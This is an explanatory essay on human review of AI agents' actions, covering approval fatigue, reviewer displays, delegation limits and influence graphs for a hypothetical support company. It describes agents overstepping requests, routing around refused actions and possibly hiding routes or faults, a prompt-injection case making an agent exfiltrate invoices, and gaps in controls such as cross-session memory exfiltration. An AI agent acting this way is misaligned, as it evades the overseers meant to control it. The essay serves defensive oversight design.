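People who approve many requests tend to stop paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, people in that test blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did not get worse.

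Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, actions had been approved automatically, for example because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows any code in the script to run.

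Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

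| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, which passes some actions to the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Rules the person set in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who set rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked about. The study shows that the company can't assume its reviewers will do well just because they have 41 items a day instead of 211. It doesn't show that fewer prompts cause worse decisions, because the designs differed in several ways and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to produce much fatigue.

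Refusing an agent's request may also fail to enforce a limit. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The person could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If the company blocks one action but leaves another path to the same outcome, the agent may find that path without intending to evade oversight.

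### What the reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better information helps reviewers. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the detailed invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

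Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

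The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The benefit of showing more facts is clearer, although reviewers using even the best display let through about one unsafe request in four. Adding a second reviewer would reduce this to about 6% if the two made mistakes independently, but their mistakes probably won't be independent if both read the same misleading description.

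The summary came from software that recorded what the agent did and which files it used, not from the agent's own account. This matters because reviewers often trust that account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. It also notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view.

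For each merge, the company could therefore show the reviewer the changed files, the tickets and notes that were in the agent's context, and whether the change affects build scripts or anything that uses the payroll credential. The agent's explanation should come last. The agent also wrote the code, so automated tests and a record of the program's system calls are useful independent evidence.

The reviewer's skills can also decline. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of automation weakens the abilities that oversight depends on, so people become less able to step in as systems become more capable. Their position paper draws on research from several fields but does not measure how fast this would happen to code reviewers. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them work that maintains their skills. The support company could have its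 reviewers fix some of the reported bugs themselves.

The company should also measure how often its reviewers catch faulty changes. If someone adds one deliberately faulty change a week to the review queue, and removes it before it can reach the build server, the company will have about 50 results after a year. If reviewers catch 40 of the 50 changes, the estimated miss rate is 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points.

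### Limits on delegation

A plan can fail if an agent passes its permissions to another agent that the plan does not cover. Muruaga's system limits this with a *scope* for each agent, which lists the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the kinds of data it may handle and the combinations of actions it may not perform. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both models computes the new scope. The new agent gets only the permissions that both its own role and the delegating agent have, and it inherits every prohibited combination from both.

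Suppose the support agent may use customer records, the memory and the code, and it starts a coding agent whose role covers the code and the build settings. The coding agent may then use only

{records, memory, code} ∩ {code, build settings} = {code}

Delegation also shrinks an agent's budget. Each resource has a blast-radius score between 0 and 1. In Muruaga's illustrations, a shared team document scores 0.40, a customer record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. An agent may use a resource only if the resource's score fits within the remaining budget, and by default the budget's limit shrinks by 30% with each delegation. If the support agent has a limit of 1.0 and has used 0.2, it has 0.8 left. The coding agent has a limit of 0.7 and inherits the 0.2 already used, so it has 0.5 left. It could edit the document but not use the customer record or the database, even if its scope included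 them.

Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent may use never grows along such a chain. But the set contains only what the agent can act on directly. A coding agent restricted to the code could still reach payroll through the build server, so the company also needs the influence graph.

To test the system against an untrusted model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, whether or not the model would have made it. On AgentDojo, the system cut the success rate of attacks that send data out from between 75% and 100% to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that change things such as calendar entries. The agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points with a simulated person giving approvals, and by 13.9 points without one.

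These results depend on a complete list of prohibited combinations. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. Even with the full list, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded. The system also doesn't keep its record of past actions between sessions, so it would not detect the support agent saving a secret to its memory on Monday and emailing it on Tuesday. Storing labels with each memory entry would close that gap.

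### Keeping the plan up to date

A plan is valid only for the graph that produced it. If someone gives the reporting agent a payroll credential, the support agent can reach payroll through its notes without passing the merge review. The company should recompute the forward set and the cut whenever it adds a tool, credential, agent or network route. It can automate this by having the system that grants permissions search the graph before making each change and reject any change that would open an unchecked path to a serious outcome.

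Guttman and Rowe prove that limits on disclosure still hold after changes beyond the cut, as long as the cut behaves as before. The company could therefore add a second production server behind the merge review without redesigning the review, if the server has no other connection to the agent. A new refund tool for the support agent would be on the agent's side of the cut and would need its own check.

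Large organisations may not know which agents they have. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners, and nearly all of them wanted an inventory of agents and their owners first. They also wanted graphs of how agents depend on each other. One worry was that agents often run with all the access of the person who created them. In a hospital, someone without permission to see patient records could get them by using the agent of a colleague who has permission. The graph needs an arrow for each permission that an agent inherits from its creator.

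The company also has to test its claims that something is isolated. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the urgency of its containment work to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early signs that an upcoming model might have critical cyberattack abilities. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment.

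The support company could do this on a smaller scale by giving a capable model the support agent's permissions and asking it to reach a dummy payroll database without going through a merge. Ordinary software should record every connection the model makes, because an untrustworthy model might not report a route it found. Each successful attempt adds an arrow to the graph.

### If everything is reachable

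The cut may be small even if the forward set contains every component, because many paths can pass through a few places. This partly answers the objection that everything in a real company is connected to everything else, which would make the forward set no help in choosing where to place oversight. If the cut is also large, the company can redesign the deployment to remove arrows.

The support company could make these changes one after another:

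| Change | What it removes | Reviews a day afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | 41 |
| Move the payroll credential to a separate machine that runs only the payroll team's scripts | The path from the build server to payroll | 35 |
| Let the support agent read only notes that staff have confirmed and cleared for all customers | Other customers' private information in replies | 5, plus the confirmations |
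| Have ordinary code count tickets for the dashboard, using categories that customers choose | The path from the agent's notes to the dashboard | 4, plus the confirmations |

After the credential is moved, reviewing the four deployments is enough again. The move also protects payroll even if a reviewer makes a mistake, as long as the payroll scripts take nothing from the build server. Restricting the agent to confirmed notes saves time only if staff confirm fewer than 30 a day. Counting tickets with ordinary code stops the agent from hiding a fault from managers, but customers can still influence the dashboard. Each ticket can change a count by only one, so Ben would have to submit many tickets to make much difference.

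Removing arrows also has drawbacks. Anthropic describes *sandboxing*, which isolates an agent's tools from other systems, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The dashboard loses the summaries the reporting agent used to write, and the support agent can no longer use a workaround until someone confirms it. The company has to decide whether each connection is useful enough to justify the reviews it requires.

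Some arrows have to stay because a support agent needs to email customers and propose fixes. The company can limit how much passes through these arrows and how quickly, for example by releasing new code to 1% of customers first.
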